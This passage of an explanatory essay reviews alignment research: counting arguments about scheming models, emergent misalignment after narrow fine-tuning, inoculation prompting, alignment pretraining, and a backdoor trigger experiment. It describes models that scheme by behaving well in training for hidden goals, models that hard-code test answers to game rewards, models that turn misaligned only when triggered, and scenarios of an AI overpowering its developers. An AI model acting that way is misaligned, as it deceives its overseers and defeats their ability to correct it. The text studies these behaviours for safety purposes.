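If the loss is compatible with many goals, one way to estimate the danger is to count them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of this argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, applied this to *schemers*, systems that behave well in training as a means to some ulterior goal. He argued that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, because a very wide range of goals could motivate scheming, whereas a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward.

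Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that networks cannot generalise. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems and generalised to new ones. There are 19,999 possible answers, so of all the functions that fit the 992 training problems, only one in 19,999 gives the right answer to any particular new problem, and almost none are right on most new problems.

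They also describe networks that Goldstein and colleagues trained to do badly on held-out data. These networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on the test set, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training with SGD found weights close to theirs that scored 98.5%. SGD therefore ended at a minimiser that generalised well, although ones that generalised badly were nearby.

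Commenters on the essay replied that the count should weight each possibility by how likely training is to produce it. Suppose training is 9,000 times as likely to produce the intended goal as any particular unintended one. A thousand unintended goals would then have a combined probability of 10%, while 81,000 would have 90%. With this weighting, the argument no longer implies that networks fail to generalise, because simple rules get large weights. Whether it still predicts bad goals depends on weights that nobody has measured.

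One commenter believed that under any reasonable weighting, the unwanted possibilities still far outweigh the wanted ones. Another asked why the same reasoning would not also rule out image classifiers and helpful assistants, which people have successfully trained. A further reply was that scheming is a special case, because a sufficiently capable planner with any long-term goal does best in training by giving the right answers, so training data cannot exclude any of these goals. The person who made this argument doubted that it describes even today's best language models well.

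In a 2023 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. The fix could have failed, since many unintended rules also fit the altered episodes, but the network learned to collect the coin.

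Belrose and Pope have refuted the unweighted count, but their conclusion that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less needs much more support. Good test scores don't provide it, because a test set from the same source as the training data can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour on it. Ordinary training on the coin game produced the wrong goal, and the researchers could correct it because they knew which alternative to rule out. The direct evidence that training makes scheming less likely is a short list of suggestions, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour suddenly.

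*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that a later version of Yudkowsky's argument, which he wrote with Nate Soares, contains no theory that data could refute. Experiments on existing models can test how training on one kind of output changes behaviour that the loss never scored, though they cannot settle what a superintelligence would do.

### Narrow training with broad effects

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, with a loss computed only on answers to coding requests. The models also became more inclined to promote anti-human views, among other things. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*.

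Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure code and on examples of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. Similar but harmless examples did not cause it, but a different dataset with no harmful content did. Its questions were about art, music and literature, and its answers expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Models fine-tuned on these answers gave misaligned answers to other questions at a noticeable rate, while models fine-tuned on popular tastes did not.

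A small calculation shows how a trait can spread from one topic to others. Let a model's tendency to give harmful answers be $3b+n$ on coding questions and $3b$ on all others. The weight $b$ controls a broad trait, and the factor 3 represents how easy pretraining has made this trait to express. The weight $n$ affects only code. Fine-tuning trains the tendency on code towards 1 and includes no examples from other topics. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches $b=0.3$ and $n=0.1$, which raises the tendency on other topics to 0.9. The solution $b=0$ and $n=1$ would leave other topics unaffected and fit the data equally well, but it is more than three times as far from the starting point.

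The broad solution here is more efficient, meaning that it fits the data with a smaller change to the weights. Tan and colleagues mention another possible reason from earlier work, that broad solutions are more stable, so small disturbances to the weights harm them less. Both ideas resemble explanations of why networks learn general rules. If they are right, the same tendency that leads a network to apply what it learned about addition to new sums can also lead it to extend bad behaviour to new topics.

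In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to search for narrower solutions. Among the runs that learned the narrow task well, they found none with better alignment on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. They varied only the schedule, so a narrow solution may still exist. They could also use a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. One would expect this if the pretrained network largely determines which outputs change together, as the kernel does in the theory of wide networks.

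How far misalignment spreads also depends on the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned way of answering questions in five domains. Models fine-tuned on misaligned answers from one domain gave more misaligned answers in the others on tasks where the aligned model had already been more accurate. The correlation was strong but rests on only six tasks.

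*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) confirms that narrow fine-tuning can cause misalignment, but describes the effect as much more brittle than earlier work implied. At first, a few aligned examples were enough to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this turned out to be mostly because of the length of the responses. After researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the meaning, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. A change that looks like new values may partly be a response to superficial features of the data.

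Emergent misalignment is evidence against the idea that training changes a model's values only when the loss refers to them. It also supports Yudkowsky's claim that controlling outputs in training is not enough, since the trainers in those experiments got exactly the code they asked for, along with changes they had not requested.

### The same answers with different prompts

Tan and colleagues found a way to keep the narrow behaviour and lose most of the broad misalignment. Before fine-tuning, they added an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted trait. At test time they left it out. They call this *inoculation prompting*. The target answers $y_i$ and the form of the loss stay the same. Only the inputs change, from $x_i$ to $x'_i$, so the model trains on

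$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f_w(x'_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The simplest test used short mathematics questions with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

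The likely reason is that the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the model gives the target word a higher probability. Suppose that without the instruction the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01. The gradient on that word's score then has size 0.99, and training pushes the model strongly toward Spanish. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.98, the gradient has size only 0.02, and training barely changes the weights.

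In experiments on emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. This greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, reward hacking or unusual tastes, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. The meaning of the prompt mattered, since a sentence about subtle errors in code also worked but a similar one that didn't mention the errors failed.

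To test the explanation further, the researchers first trained a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". Later, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction. "You are Alice" was noticeably weaker against capitals, and the researchers do not know why.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method in four settings where the training answers combined a useful skill with a bad habit. For each candidate prompt, they measured how strongly it brought out the bad habit before training and how well it worked as an inoculation. The table gives the correlation between these two measurements.

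| Skill | Bad habit in the training answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | Hard-coding the answer to the visible test | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambience | 0.90 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with whatever the user proposes | 0.57 |
| Persuasive replies | Toxic language | 0.69 |

The first correlation is for the model Mixtral. This way of choosing a prompt failed with Qwen 2, which had no earlier training in following instructions, because none of the prompts brought out hard-coding beforehand. Inoculation still worked on Qwen 2. Even when every training answer hard-coded its result, training with two of the four prompts produced a model that solved more problems correctly than the original.

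In the restaurant task, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Penalties such as IRM are meant to remove shortcuts without anyone having to identify them, but they mostly fail. Inoculation does better here, but someone has to know what the shortcut is and describe it. It can also be sensitive to wording. In the mathematics task, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right, and changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

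These experiments fit Turner's description of a loss well, because the same answers taught the models different things depending on the prompts that came with them. They also show that trainers have some of the control over inner properties that Yudkowsky denies in step 4 of his argument, though not a general method for choosing goals. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions, and that a short prompt about writing code could bring the misalignment back even though it contained no request for misaligned answers. They suggest that training may have tied the trait to certain contexts instead of preventing the models from learning it.

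### Training text about well-behaved AI

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has many tendencies. Turner had suggested that helpful values might become more likely if the training text included more examples of people helping each other. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suspected that a model might learn how an AI is supposed to behave from the many stories and articles about dangerous AI in ordinary training text.

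Researchers trained four language models with 6.9 billion weights each on about 550 billion tokens. One model used ordinary text, and another used text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations act either well or badly. The loss was the usual one for predicting the next word.

To measure the result, they wrote 4,174 questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations from the article-based questions but not from the textbook-based ones. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

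| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is more informative because its questions had no matching documents. The good examples worked there too, but the bad ones had no effect. Choosing at random between the two options would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect the lack of a firm preference.

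The difference persisted after further training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models in the same way, on conversations and then on human-style preferences between answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, and the model trained on good examples did so on 9%. The model trained on text about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target, but the result also shows how hard it is to predict the effect of such data.

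Adding the documents only during the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Average performance on seven tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points. So a trainer can shift how a model answers questions about its conduct without adding a term to the loss or knowing which weights are responsible. The trainer still has to choose the behaviour to illustrate, and the model learns it from examples in the documents rather than from a defined goal.

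### What the tests cannot observe

Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. A model could learn that assistants in such stories choose the aligned action, and so choose it on a two-option test, but act differently in a long task with real consequences. Their main results do not include tasks of that kind.

Hubinger and colleagues define goals by a network's internal structure, so behaviour alone would not show whether training had instilled one. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but has no goal, because it does not search for ways to do so. None of these experiments located an objective inside a model, and *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

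Belrose and Pope think that a goal is a way of summarising patterns of behaviour, and that there may be nothing further to find. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one a learned classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The classifier's score is the system's internal objective, but nobody could work out from this how the system behaves. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff clean the room constantly and never operate, because the classifier gives that plan an extreme score.

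If Belrose and Pope are right, developers do not have to look for a hidden goal and need only ensure good behaviour in every situation that is likely to occur. Untested situations would still be a problem, since Belrose and Pope agree that two systems with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation. Yudkowsky expects the most dangerous situations, such as a real opportunity to overpower the developers, to first arise when it is too late to correct the system.

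Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 samples of insecure code whose prompts contained a trigger and 6,000 samples of secure code whose prompts did not. The model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so ordinary tests would miss the problem. An inoculation prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token" prevented most of the misalignment without identifying the trigger. Prompts that did not mention a trigger worked much less well, so the trainers still had to suspect that there was one.
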